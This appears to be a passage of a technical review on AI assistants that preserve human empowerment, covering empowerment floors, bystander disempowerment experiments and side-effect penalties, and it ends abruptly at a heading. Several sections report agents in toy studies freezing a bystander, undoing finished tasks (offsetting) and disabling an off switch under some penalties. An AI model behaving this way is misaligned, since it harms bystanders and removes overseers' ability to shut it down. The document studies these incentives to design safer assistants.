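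The grid world supports this argument. When the person started in the center and the true goal was missing from the candidates, goal inference succeeded in 55 percent of trials and empowerment in all of them. But goal inference did just as badly when every cell was a candidate, so the missing goal was not its only problem. Du and colleagues didn't test hindsight optimization. An assistant that accounted for how much covering each possible goal would hinder the person, and predicted that people wait beside a covered goal, might have avoided many of these deadlocks without a bonus.

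A designer can get a similar effect by reserving part of the assistant's belief for goals that are not on the list. Suppose the assistant gives Lisbon 0.9 and Oslo 0.1 but reserves 20 percent of its belief, spread evenly over all eight cities. Lisbon's probability is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2/8 = 0.745, which is above the limit of 0.64, so the assistant books. With 40 percent reserved, Lisbon's probability is only 0.59, so the assistant waits. The designer has to set the size of the reserve by hand too, but it has a clear meaning and can be estimated from how often past users wanted something that was not on the list.

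Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to keep the list complete in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*. Their robot arm has no fixed set of goals. A language model receives a description of the scene and suggests what the person might want to do next, such as opening the oven, and it suggests new goals as the scene changes. The system collects suggestions until it estimates that another one would have at least a 95 percent chance of repeating a goal it has already seen. The estimate is:

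$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \frac{\text{goals suggested exactly once}}{\text{total suggestions}}$$

With 40 suggestions, for example, the system can stop if only two goals have come up exactly once. This check measures how well the list covers what the language model would suggest, which may differ from what the person wants. The system also drops most goals that come up only once, so unusual goals are the most likely to be missing from the list.

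Fu and colleagues therefore added a check for missing goals. The system compares the direction of the person's joystick input with the direction it would move for each candidate goal. If the input points away from all of them, the system returns full control to the person. It helps only when one goal has a probability above 0.8, and then it contributes only a tenth of the command that moves the arm.

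Twelve people tried the system on a range of tabletop tasks. They succeeded about as often and as quickly as they did without help, but spent less time steering, and 11 of the 12 preferred it to the three alternatives, including unassisted control. The study is good evidence that an assistant can work with an open-ended list and that users accept it stepping back when nothing fits. Like BRACE, the system falls back on the person's own control, so the study doesn't test whether falling back on empowerment would do better.

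### When the assistant is confident but wrong

All three mechanisms depend on the assistant recognizing that it is unsure. If it is confident in the wrong goal, the threshold is never triggered, the weight on empowerment shrinks to almost nothing, and the belief-weighted sum favors committing to that goal.

This can easily happen when the true goal is missing from the list, because the probabilities of the listed goals still have to add up to 1. Suppose the traveler who wants to go to Athens reads three articles about beaches, and the assistant assumes that someone going to Lisbon is three times as likely to read each one as someone going to Oslo. If both cities start at 0.5, the probability of Lisbon rises to 0.75 after one article, 0.9 after two and 0.96 after three. The assistant is now almost certain of Lisbon, although it has learned only that Lisbon fits better than Oslo.

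Fu and colleagues' check would catch some cases like this, but it is lenient. It flags an input only if the input points more than 90 degrees away from every candidate, so one that points 80 degrees away from the nearest candidate still passes. The more candidates there are in different directions, the more likely an input is to pass. The check would also miss the deadlock in the grid world, because a waiting person is not moving in any direction.

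A real robot had a similar problem in the feeding study. Its camera sometimes located a bite of food slightly wrong, so the position the person was aiming for was not among the robot's targets. When people tried to correct the fork, the assistant kept moving it back to the wrong place. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the assistant should detect this kind of conflict and reduce its help.

Farhadi and colleagues try to make wrong beliefs less harmful by training the part of BRACE that infers goals together with the part that decides how much to help. They found that beliefs could be statistically accurate and still lead the system to help at the wrong times. In joint training, poor performance on the task also changes how the system infers goals. The success rate was 81.5 percent when they trained the goal model first and then left it unchanged. When they kept training it with the rest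 of the system, the success rate rose to 94.9 percent and the average time fell from 4.13 to 3.08 seconds.

This is a large improvement, but it makes the fallback harder to design. Joint training adjusts the system's probabilities to improve performance, so 0.64 for Lisbon may no longer mean that 64 percent of such travelers want to go there. If it doesn't, a threshold based on that number is no longer justified. The method also needs training tasks with known goals, and BRACE chooses among a fixed set of goals, so joint training does not help a person whose goal is not in that set.

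As another precaution, Fu and colleagues cap the probability the assistant can assign to any goal at 0.95, which lets it revise its estimate more quickly when the person does something unexpected. In the ticket example, the cap can again prevent the assistant from committing. If the refundable tickets work 97 percent of the time, the assistant books Lisbon once its probability is above 0.97², or about 0.94, which the cap allows. At 98 percent, the threshold is about 0.96, which is above the cap, so the assistant never books, however often the traveler asks.

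## Setting a minimum level of human empowerment

In the hybrid designs above, a large enough task reward or enough confidence in one goal can outweigh all of a person's remaining options. Designers can rule this out with an empowerment floor. The assistant pursues its task as usual but must keep the person's empowerment at or above a level $b$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{human empowerment} \ge b$$

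Here $\pi$ is the assistant's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and $R$ is the task reward. The level $b$ can be a fixed number, such as 1 bit, or come from a baseline, such as the empowerment the person had before the assistant acted.

### What the limit applies to

The weakest kind of floor applies only to average empowerment over time. Suppose the floor is 1 bit and the trip is ten days away. The assistant can hold all eight refundable tickets for four days, which gives the traveler 3 bits on each of those days, and then buy the non-refundable ticket to Lisbon, which leaves the traveler with 0 bits for the other six. The average is 12/10 = 1.2 bits, so the assistant meets the floor even though the traveler has no choice for most of the period.

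Requiring empowerment to be at least $b$ in every state prevents this. A surplus on Monday then cannot make up for a shortage on Friday.

A stricter rule drops the number $b$. The assistant compares plans by empowerment and uses the task reward only to break ties. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic ordering, because dictionaries compare the second letters of two words only when the first letters match. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains that even a tiny gain in the first priority then outweighs any gain in the second. The assistant would not give up even the least interesting of the eight cities for any reward. The paper considers such an ordering appropriate only where the objectives cannot be traded off, which may be less common in practice.

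A milder version prioritizes empowerment only up to a cap of $b$. With a cap of 1 bit, two refundable tickets count as much as eight, so the task reward decides between them.

Ordinary weights can imitate a strict priority if they are far enough apart. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses this method to rank deference to people, access to the off switch, truthfulness and low impact above the task. The method works only if the task reward has an upper limit and even the mildest violation lowers the higher-priority score by some minimum amount. For example, if task rewards lie between 0 and 1 and losing one city out of eight reduces empowerment by 0.19 bits, the weight on empowerment must be above 1/0.19, or about 5.2. Losing one city out of 1,024 reduces empowerment by only 0.0014 bits, so the weight must be above 700.

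### The ticket example with a one-bit floor

If every state has a one-bit floor, or any floor above zero, the assistant can never buy the non-refundable ticket to Lisbon, because the purchase leaves the traveler with 0 bits. A higher reward or stronger evidence that the traveler wanted Lisbon could eventually lead to the purchase in the weighted designs, but not here, unless the designer lets the traveler waive the floor.

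The rule does not protect the traveler's empowerment above the floor. The assistant will exchange the eight refundable tickets for two, which leaves exactly 1 bit, even if the exchange saves only one cent. With a weight of 0.2 per bit, the same exchange would have to earn at least 0.4. The rule also doesn't determine which two cities remain, so Oslo and Athens satisfy the floor just as well as a pair that includes Lisbon.

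A floor restricts commitment more firmly than a weighted sum does, but it protects less of the empowerment a person has above the minimum. A designer could add a small weight on empowerment above the floor to discourage careless losses, but would then have to choose both the floor and the weight. The floor also means little until the designer decides which choices count. For example, a traveler whose only ticket is to Lisbon still has 1 bit of empowerment if the choice between tea and coffee on the plane counts.

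### How a floor becomes a weight

The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to put a price on breaking the constraint. This price is a Lagrange multiplier, written $\lambda$. For a limit on average empowerment, the assistant maximizes:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = V_R(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(V_{\mathcal{E}}(\pi) - b\big)$$

$V_R$ is the average task reward under the policy, and $V_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the average empowerment. $\lambda b$ is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The remaining terms are the task reward plus $\lambda$ times empowerment, the same weighted sum that Du and colleagues used. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, for limits on averages, the constrained and weighted problems lead to the same set of best possible trade-offs.

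The difference is that the designer chooses the floor and the floor then determines the weight. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual update. After each period, the system compares the average empowerment in that period, $\bar{\mathcal{E}}$, with the floor and adjusts the multiplier by a small step $\eta$:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda - \eta\,(\bar{\mathcal{E}} - b)\big)$$

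Suppose one traveler a day asks for the non-refundable ticket to Lisbon, which is worth 1, while keeping eight cities open gives 3 bits. The floor is an average of 1 bit and the step is 0.1:

1. The multiplier starts at 0.3, so 3 bits are worth 0.9. The assistant buys the ticket, leaving 0 bits, and the multiplier rises to 0.4.
2. The 3 bits are now worth 1.2. The assistant refuses the next traveler, who keeps 3 bits, and the multiplier falls to 0.2.
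3. The assistant buys for the next two travelers, which brings the multiplier back to 0.4, and then refuses again.

From then on, it grants two out of three requests. Average empowerment is exactly 1 bit, as the floor requires, but the travelers it refuses are no different from those it helps.

No fixed weight produces this pattern. The assistant always buys if the weight is below 1/3 and never buys if it is above. At exactly 1/3 the choices tie, so the weight doesn't determine whether the assistant buys for two travelers out of three, for all of them, or for none. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove the same point with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another place. They solve the problem by adjusting the multiplier while the agent is in use. They prove that the agent then meets its requirements in the long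 run and gets close to the best possible reward. In a simulation with four regions and different minimum times for each, all 100 runs met the requirements.

A limit in every state needs a different multiplier. Suppose the assistant can also exchange the eight tickets for two cheaper refundable ones:

| Choice | Task reward | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Keep eight refundable tickets | 0 | 3 bits |
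| Exchange them for two refundable tickets | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Buy the non-refundable ticket to Lisbon | 1 | 0 bits |

With a one-bit floor in every state, the exchange is the best choice. Without the floor, no weight $\lambda$ would make the assistant choose it, because its score of 0.5 + $\lambda$ is higher than Lisbon's only if $\lambda$ is above 0.5, and higher than the score for keeping all eight options only if $\lambda$ is below 0.25. As $\lambda$ rises, the assistant switches directly from Lisbon, which leaves no options, to keeping all eight.

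A multiplier that varies by state solves this. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses one to train robots from human corrections. In the ticket example, the multiplier could be 0.6 after the Lisbon purchase and 0 everywhere else. Buying Lisbon then gets a score of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the exchange gets 0.5. Keeping all eight gets 0 because a surplus above the floor no longer adds to the score.

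### When empowerment depends on the assistant's own policy

These methods assume that each state has a fixed amount of empowerment, regardless of the assistant's policy. But the eight tickets give the traveler 0 bits of empowerment if the assistant's policy is to ignore requests. Changing the policy therefore changes the empowerment of every state, including the values that the system used to set the multiplier.

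Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study problems in which a learner's choice of policy changes the rewards and how the world responds. Heitzig and Potham note that an assistant following their measure of power faces such a problem. Mandal and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, repeated re-optimization can settle on a stable policy, one that is best under the conditions it creates.

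A stable policy can still be a bad one. Suppose the assistant starts by ignoring all requests. The traveler then has 0 bits of empowerment in every state, so keeping eight tickets appears no better for the traveler than keeping one. If the assistant re-optimizes with those numbers, it has nothing to gain by starting to listen.

The multiplier argument can also fail for a mathematical reason, which is that randomly mixing two policies that respect the floor can produce one that breaks it. Suppose a machine has two buttons. Under one policy, the left button buys a ticket to Lisbon and the right button buys a ticket to Oslo. Under another, the buttons are reversed. Each policy gives the traveler 1 bit of empowerment. But if the assistant secretly flips a coin before every purchase to decide which policy to follow, the traveler's choice of button has no influence on the destination, and the traveler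 has 0 bits.

This can't happen with an ordinary reward, because a random mixture of two policies gets the average of the rewards they get separately. The multiplier argument depends on that property. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows how to handle some goals that no fixed reward can express, by letting the reward change as the policy learns. But the method only covers goals for which a mixture of policies scores at least as well as the average of their separate scores, and in the button example the mixture scores worse.

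A similar failure can occur when a designer doesn't know exactly how the world behaves and wants the limit to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the constrained problem and the weighted one have different best values, even for ordinary rewards.

### When nothing satisfies the floor

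Heitzig and Potham mention that their power measure could be used to set a floor. An assistant could optimize something else while ensuring that long-term human power never decreases, or never falls below its starting level. They warn that there may be no policy that satisfies this constraint. They do not develop the idea further and instead study an assistant whose only objective is human power.

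In the ticket example, the floor can easily become impossible to meet. If a strike cancels every flight except the one to Lisbon, the traveler has 0 bits of empowerment whatever the assistant does. A one-bit floor then rules out every action, including doing nothing, and gives the assistant no way to choose among them.

The self-adjusting multiplier handles this badly. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' guarantee requires at least one policy that exceeds every minimum by some margin. Without one, the multiplier keeps rising. With the earlier numbers, a 30-day strike would raise it from 0.3 to 3.3. After the strike, each refusal leaves a traveler with 3 bits and lowers the multiplier by 0.2, so the assistant would refuse every request for 15 days because of a shortage it did not cause.

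Under the capped priority rule, the assistant always has a plan to choose. It picks the one with the smallest shortfall below the floor and breaks ties by task reward. During the strike, every plan has the same shortfall, so the assistant can buy the ticket to Lisbon.

But the capped rule causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the example of a robot with an absolute rule against killing anyone. Driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident, so the robot might refuse to take the car to fetch a coffee. Similarly, if airlines sometimes cancel flights, a third refundable ticket makes it slightly less likely that the traveler will end up with fewer than two options, and each additional ticket reduces that risk further. The assistant would therefore refuse to give up any ticket,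 as it did when it maximized only empowerment.

The designer can avoid this by accepting a small risk of falling below the floor. Suppose airlines cancel one flight in ten, independently of each other, and the designer accepts a 1 percent chance that fewer than two flights remain. Three tickets are not enough, because that chance would be 2.8 percent. With four tickets it would be about 0.4 percent, so the assistant can give up the other four.

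### Protecting the last bit of choice

Heitzig and Potham's own objective contains something similar to a floor, but it protects people from losing power to one another. It combines the power $I_h$ of each person $h$ into a total:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The parameter $\xi > 0$ sets how strongly the assistant avoids inequality. Each person adds a penalty of $2^{-\xi I_h}$, which is 1 for someone with no power and shrinks toward 0 as their power grows. Making a powerful person even more powerful therefore reduces the total penalty very little.

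The result about a person's last bit follows from these penalties. If someone falls from 1 bit to 0, their penalty rises from $2^{-\xi}$ to 1. If $k$ other people each have 1 bit, their penalties add up to $k \cdot 2^{-\xi}$, and even unlimited power could only reduce that sum to 0. Their gains can't make up for the loss if

$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$$

With $\xi = 1$, this protects a person's last bit against the gains of one other person. With $\xi = 2$ it protects against three, and with $\xi = 10$ against 1,023. Protecting against eight billion people would take a value of about 33. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, recommend a value of at least 1 and give 1 as an example. The protection is weak at that value, because two people who each go from 1 bit to more than 2 bits (from two options to more than four) are enough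 to justify taking a third person's last bit.

Unlike a floor, which may be impossible to meet, this formula can rank any set of choices. But it weighs one person's power only against other people's. The assistant in Heitzig and Potham's model has no task reward, so the result does not show how to stop an assistant from trading someone's last bit of power for success at a task. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

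### How often assistants disempower bystanders

A minimum can also cover bystanders. The best evidence that bystanders need one comes from Disempower-Grid, a set of grid worlds that Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) introduced in *When Empowerment Disempowers* and extended in the revised version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They count a bystander as disempowered if that person can expect less effective empowerment over time than with a reference assistant, which acts randomly in their tests. In the 400 generated layouts, the highest rate of bystander disempowerment, 96 percent, came from an assistant that pursued the user's goal, so a minimum for bystanders would be useful even in a system that does not try to empower its user.

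Disempowerment rates don't show how often an assistant would leave a bystander below a minimum level of empowerment. A bystander who drops from 3 bits to 2.9 counts as disempowered, while one who has 0.2 bits with either assistant does not. The rates also depend on the layouts. Yang and colleagues' program surrounded the user with boxes and placed the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path, so the bystander usually had more freedom to lose.

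To estimate empowerment, they simulated each possible first move many times, with everyone moving randomly afterwards, and measured how much that move revealed about the person's final position. The estimate for each state doesn't depend on the assistant's policy, so a designer could use it with the multiplier method. But it would also fail to detect an assistant that leaves every path open and then blocks whichever one the person takes.

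Yang and colleagues also examined how disempowerment happens in four hand-designed layouts. In one, the assistant pushed a box into a hallway, which freed the user but trapped the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without moving the box, so guaranteeing the bystander a minimum level of empowerment would not have made the user worse off. In another layout, the assistant learned to freeze the bystander for four steps at a time, and did so more often as training went on, although its only objective was the user's empowerment.

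The revised version adds a theorem about actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. Suppose each such action lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.5 bits, and the assistant takes four more of them than the reference assistant would. Those extra actions lower the bystander's empowerment by at least 2 bits. If the assistant's other behavior raises it by less than 2 bits, the assistant has disempowered the bystander. The theorem mostly adds up losses and gains, but it identifies the actions that a floor would have to block.

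### Adding two people's empowerment or setting a floor for each

Yang and colleagues tested one remedy, joint empowerment, in which the assistant maximizes the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 versions of the hallway layout that kept the walls and boxes the same but moved the goals and the keys needed to enter them. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant could not push the box there.

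In 52 percent of those 106 layouts, the joint assistant increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it had no significant effect on it. This surprised Yang and colleagues, who had expected that adding the bystander to the objective would not fully solve the problem. But the user reached the goal less often than with the assistant that served only the user, while the bystander did better (p < 0.001 for both). A conference abstract by the same team, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (2025), describes such methods as empowering one person "without harming another" and does not mention that the user reaches the goal less often. The revised paper suggests that an assistant that accepts this tradeoff may fit society's values better, depending on whose interests it should serve.

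Maximizing the sum of two people's empowerment can leave the user with fewer options than guaranteeing the other person a minimum. Suppose ten flights to different cities each have one seat left, and the assistant can reserve each seat for either its user or another traveler. If the user gets eight seats and the other traveler gets two, they have 3 bits and 1 bit of empowerment, for a total of 4. If each gets five, they have about 2.32 bits each, for a total of about 4.64. An assistant that maximizes the sum therefore reserves five seats for each person. An assistant that maximizes the user's empowerment while guaranteeing the other traveler at least one bit reserves eight seats for the user and two for the other traveler.

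In other cases, maximizing the sum leaves the bystander with too little empowerment. Suppose canceling one of a bystander's two flights would let the user choose among 16 cities instead of four. The user gains 2 bits and the bystander loses 1, so the cancellation raises the sum even though it leaves the bystander with no choice. Requiring at least one bit for each person would rule out the cancellation.

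Separate floors have drawbacks. A bystander with ten options could lose eight of them and still meet a floor of two. The assistant may also be unable to meet two people's floors at once, even if it could meet either one alone. If only three seats are left, it can give two options to either traveler but not to both, and the designer needs another rule to decide who gets them. Yang and colleagues point out that joint empowerment would be hard to use with many bystanders because the assistant has to know what each of them can do. Setting a floor for every bystander requires the same knowledge.

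No published experiment appears to have tested a minimum level of human empowerment. The closest is in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020), where a simulated ball could take a short route through a tunnel, which limited its control over its movement, or a longer, safer route. Adding the ball's empowerment to its reward changed which route it preferred. That experiment weighted empowerment but set no minimum, and it involved no person. Disempower-Grid would be a good place to start, since researchers could replace the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment with an objective that maximizes the user's while keeping the bystander's above a minimum. They would need to report how often each person fell below the minimum and how many layouts had no policy that could satisfy it, because average empowerment would hide both.

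## Choosing what a loss of empowerment is measured against

A rule that forbids an assistant from reducing a person's empowerment needs a baseline, because the same action can be a loss compared with one situation and a gain compared with another. Suppose a traveler's budget covers a flight to any one of four cities, which is 2 bits of empowerment. The assistant finds cheaper fares and raises this to eight cities, or 3 bits. It then spends part of the budget on a hotel, which leaves five cities, or 2.32 bits. Meanwhile, fares have risen, so without the assistant the traveler could now afford only two cities, or 1 bit.

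| Baseline | Empowerment in the baseline | Change if five cities remain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state: the situation before the assistant did anything | 2 bits | +0.32 |
| Never acted: the present if the assistant had done nothing from the start | 1 bit | +1.32 |
| Nothing at this step: the present if the assistant had skipped only its latest action | 3 bits | −0.68 |
| Reference policy: the average result of an assistant that acts at random | 1.77 bits | +0.55 |
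| Unaided person: what the traveler could do alone | 1 bit | +1.32 |

The random assistant in the table is equally likely to keep all eight cities (3 bits), book the hotel (2.32 bits), or spend the whole budget (0 bits), so it averages 1.77 bits. The unaided traveler has the same 1 bit as in the "never acted" row only if they can still find flights as well as they used to.

A rule against any loss would forbid the hotel booking under one of these baselines and allow it under the other four.

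### Penalties for side effects

Most of what researchers know about baselines comes from work on side effects, the unwanted changes an AI agent makes while doing a task, such as breaking a vase that stands in its way. The usual remedy subtracts a penalty from the task reward:

$$R(s,a) - \beta \cdot d(s, s_{\text{base}})$$

Here $d$ measures how far the current state $s$ is from the baseline state, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treat the baseline and the measure $d$ as separate choices, each of which can cause its own problems. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state $y$:

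$$d(s, s_{\text{base}}) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y} \max\big(\text{Reach}(s_{\text{base}}, y) - \text{Reach}(s, y),\, 0\big)$$

$|S|$ is the number of states. Reach is 1 if the agent is already in $y$, decreases with the number of steps needed to get there, and is 0 if the agent cannot get there.

Because relative reachability takes a maximum with 0, gaining one state does not make up for losing another, as it can with empowerment. If an assistant replaced the traveler's four cities with four different ones, the traveler would still have 2 bits, so a penalty on lost bits would be zero. Relative reachability over all eight cities would be 4/8 = 0.5, ignoring travel time. Krakovna and colleagues give this as a reason not to simply penalize a drop in empowerment from the baseline.

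Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related method, attainable utility preservation. It uses a set of extra reward functions that have nothing to do with the task, and penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could do on each of them:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could still collect under the $i$-th function after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing at this step. The extra functions can be random. Turner and colleagues used 30 in their main tests but found that five were enough to prevent side effects.

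### Measuring a person's options instead of the agent's

Both methods protect the agent's own options, so that it can still do whatever people ask if they later correct its objective. This protects people only indirectly. If an assistant moves all eight tickets into an account that only it controls, it can still send the traveler anywhere, so its own options are unchanged. But the traveler can no longer use any of the tickets without its help.

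A designer could protect the traveler directly by replacing Reach with Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment capability. The penalty is then the average drop in the person's discounted chance of reaching each goal. An agent can learn its own abilities by acting, but it needs a model of the person to estimate that person's abilities.

A penalty based on a person's options should count only losses, because the assistant is meant to increase those options. Attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains, because an agent that is about to be shut down can gain a great deal by preventing it. A designer could still add a separate penalty for gains in the assistant's own abilities. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn that an agent can get around a limit on its own gains by creating a second agent or persuading a person to act for it. This works less well against a measure of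 the traveler's options, because a canceled ticket is a loss to the traveler no matter who canceled it.

The hardest change is to the inaction baseline. The person keeps acting when the assistant does nothing, so the baseline has to include a forecast of what they would do. If the traveler would have bought the non-refundable ticket to Lisbon anyway, Lisbon is also their only option in the baseline, and the assistant can buy the ticket for them without causing any loss. A baseline can therefore solve the commitment problem, but only if the assistant can predict that the traveler would choose Lisbon, which again requires goal inference.

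### The starting state and interference

If the baseline is the starting state, the assistant is held responsible for every change in the world, including changes it did not cause. When fares rise and the traveler can afford only two cities instead of four, the assistant has a reason to stop the rise, perhaps by reserving seats that other people need. If the traveler decides to buy the ticket to Lisbon without any help, the assistant also has a reason to prevent the purchase.

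Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries sushi toward a hungry person. The agent only had to reach a goal square, and the sushi was not in its way. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt, because once someone eats it, no future state can contain it. With the "never acted" and "nothing at this step" baselines, the agents left it on the belt.

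*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) formally defines an interference incentive. A penalty or bonus creates one if an agent with no task could score higher by departing from a default policy such as doing nothing. In the paper's simplest example, the world has two states. Left alone, it moves from the first to the second and can never return, but the agent can hold it in the first. If the agent gets a bonus for staying able to reach whichever state a future task requires, and the discount is 0.99, it will hold the world in the first state unless the second is at least 100 times as likely to be needed as the first.

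They solve this by counting a future task only to the extent that it would also have been achievable by default. They prove that this removes the interference incentive when nothing in the world is random. In the sushi world, agents that used a neural network to estimate the bonus interfered 0.64 times per episode without this filter and 0.05 times with it. The filter did not change how often they caused side effects in the other test worlds. However, it also gives the agent no credit for making new things possible, so an assistant with this bonus alone would have no reason to increase the traveler's options from four cities to eight.

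### "Never acted" and undoing good results

Comparing the present with a world in which the assistant never acted gives it no reason to interfere with rising fares, since fares rise in both. But the comparison continues after the assistant finishes its task. Suppose it earns a reward for buying the ticket to Lisbon and then receives a daily penalty because the traveler can no longer go anywhere else. Once it has the reward, it can end the penalty by canceling the ticket during the airline's 24-hour grace period.

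Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, and tested for it with a vase on a conveyor belt that would fall off the end and break. The agent earned 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. With the "never acted" baseline, many versions of the agent collected the points and then put the vase back, because the vase breaks if the agent never acts. Versions that penalized only irreversible losses did not do this, because removing the vase can be undone and so was not penalized. No version did it with the "nothing at this step" baseline.

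Turner and colleagues ran similar tests, with a moving pallet in place of the sushi, and added one in which the agent could disable its off switch. Every penalty in this table also prevented ordinary side effects, such as pushing a crate into a corner.

| Penalty | Leaves the pallet alone | Leaves the vase safe | Leaves the off switch working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, nothing at this step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
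| Same, but counting only losses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, starting state | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, never acted | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability, never acted | Yes | No | No |

An agent with no penalty left the pallet alone and the vase safe, so the penalties caused those two failures. Each of these tiny worlds was built to expose one incentive, so the results show that the incentives exist but not how often they would matter in practice. The penalties also measured the agent's options, not the user's. The two penalties that count only losses did not protect the off switch, because the agent loses options by being shut down but not by staying on. If the penalties measured the user's options, disabling the switch would count as a loss, as long as the designer includes "the assistant is off" among the goals.

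Undoing an earlier action is sometimes right. In another example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The "never acted" baseline gives it a reason to do so. To stop the agent from also undoing its task, Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding it for as long as the task stays done, so that it would lose future reward by canceling the ticket.

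*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises three objections to this. A reward large enough to prevent undoing may also be large enough to outweigh real harm. Some tasks have no point at which they are done. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. The paper proposes using a causal model to distinguish the results of the task, which the agent should leave in place, from the steps it took along the way, which it may reverse. So far this proposal is only theoretical, and it applies only to tasks with a clear goal.

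Naiff and Goel suggest restarting the comparison at regular intervals as a compromise. The agent would then have a reason to undo a change it made a minute ago but not one it made last year. Undoing old changes is more dangerous because people have made plans around them. For example, a traveler who has booked a hotel in Lisbon and taken time off work for the trip is worse off if the assistant restores their choice of eight cities.

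The "never acted" baseline can also be too low, because it lets the assistant take away more when the person would have been worse off without it. In the opening example, this baseline gives the traveler only 1 bit, so the assistant could discard six of the eight cities it found without causing a loss by this measure.

Chance is another difficulty. Suppose a person walking through a room knocks over a vase 10 percent of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and should not break the vase itself in the others. The comparison therefore has to assume the same chance events in both worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues see no clear way to do that outside a simulator. Lindner and colleagues add that in a world where small actions have large and unpredictable effects, everything the agent does takes it far from the baseline. Any penalty strong enough to prevent real harm then stops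 the agent from acting at all.

### "Nothing at this step" and gradual loss

Attainable utility preservation compares each action with doing nothing at that moment because this baseline avoids both interference and offsetting. The baseline also fits the common intuition that taking away an option the traveler already has counts as a loss, even if the assistant provided that option.

A limit on the loss from each action can still allow a large loss through a series of small ones. Suppose no single action may reduce the traveler's empowerment by more than 0.3 bits. Booking the hotel reduces it by 0.68 bits at once, so the rule forbids it. But the assistant may go from eight cities to seven (0.19 bits), then to six (0.22) and then to five (0.26), for the same total. Starting from 1,024 cities, it could go down to five, one city at a time, before the rule stopped it. Adding up the losses would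 solve this, but only for losses the assistant can foresee when it acts.

Many losses happen some time after the action that causes them. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. A penalty that compares only the immediate results of acting and doing nothing therefore misses the loss. The standard solution is to simulate two futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing more, and one in which it does nothing at all. The penalty for the action is the difference between them.

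These simulations have two weaknesses. First, in the open-door example, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it later. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. Second, Lindner and colleagues point out that the simulated agent cannot finish what it starts, so an agent that jumps cannot plan its landing. Similarly, an assistant that has to cancel one reservation before making a better one would appear, in the simulation, to leave the traveler with neither.

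Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car is no worse than a crash, so the agent is not penalized for it. An assistant that steers a wheelchair across a busy street would raise the same problem. If the assistant stops halfway, the user may have almost no control over what happens next, so nearly anything else it does counts as a gain.

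The 2020 paper describes the baseline as what happens by default, good or bad, because an agent is not responsible for harm it did not cause, whereas Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a safe policy. The first view suits a cleaning robot, which can stop at any time. The second is more sensible for an assistant that someone already relies on, because stopping can itself cause harm. The designer could then replace "do nothing" with a policy such as "follow the road" or "finish crossing", but would have to define it separately for each task.

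### Random action as a reference

A reference policy can take actions, including unsafe ones. The Disempower-Grid experiments, for example, compared each assistant with one that acted randomly. A random reference is easy to compute and works well for ranking assistants in the same test, but it depends too much on the list of available actions to be a good limit on what an assistant may do. If the random assistant in the opening example had a second way to spend the whole budget, its average would fall from 1.77 bits to 1.33, and the gain from booking the hotel would rise from 0.55 bits to 0.99, even though the booking was the same.

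### How the unaided person changes over time

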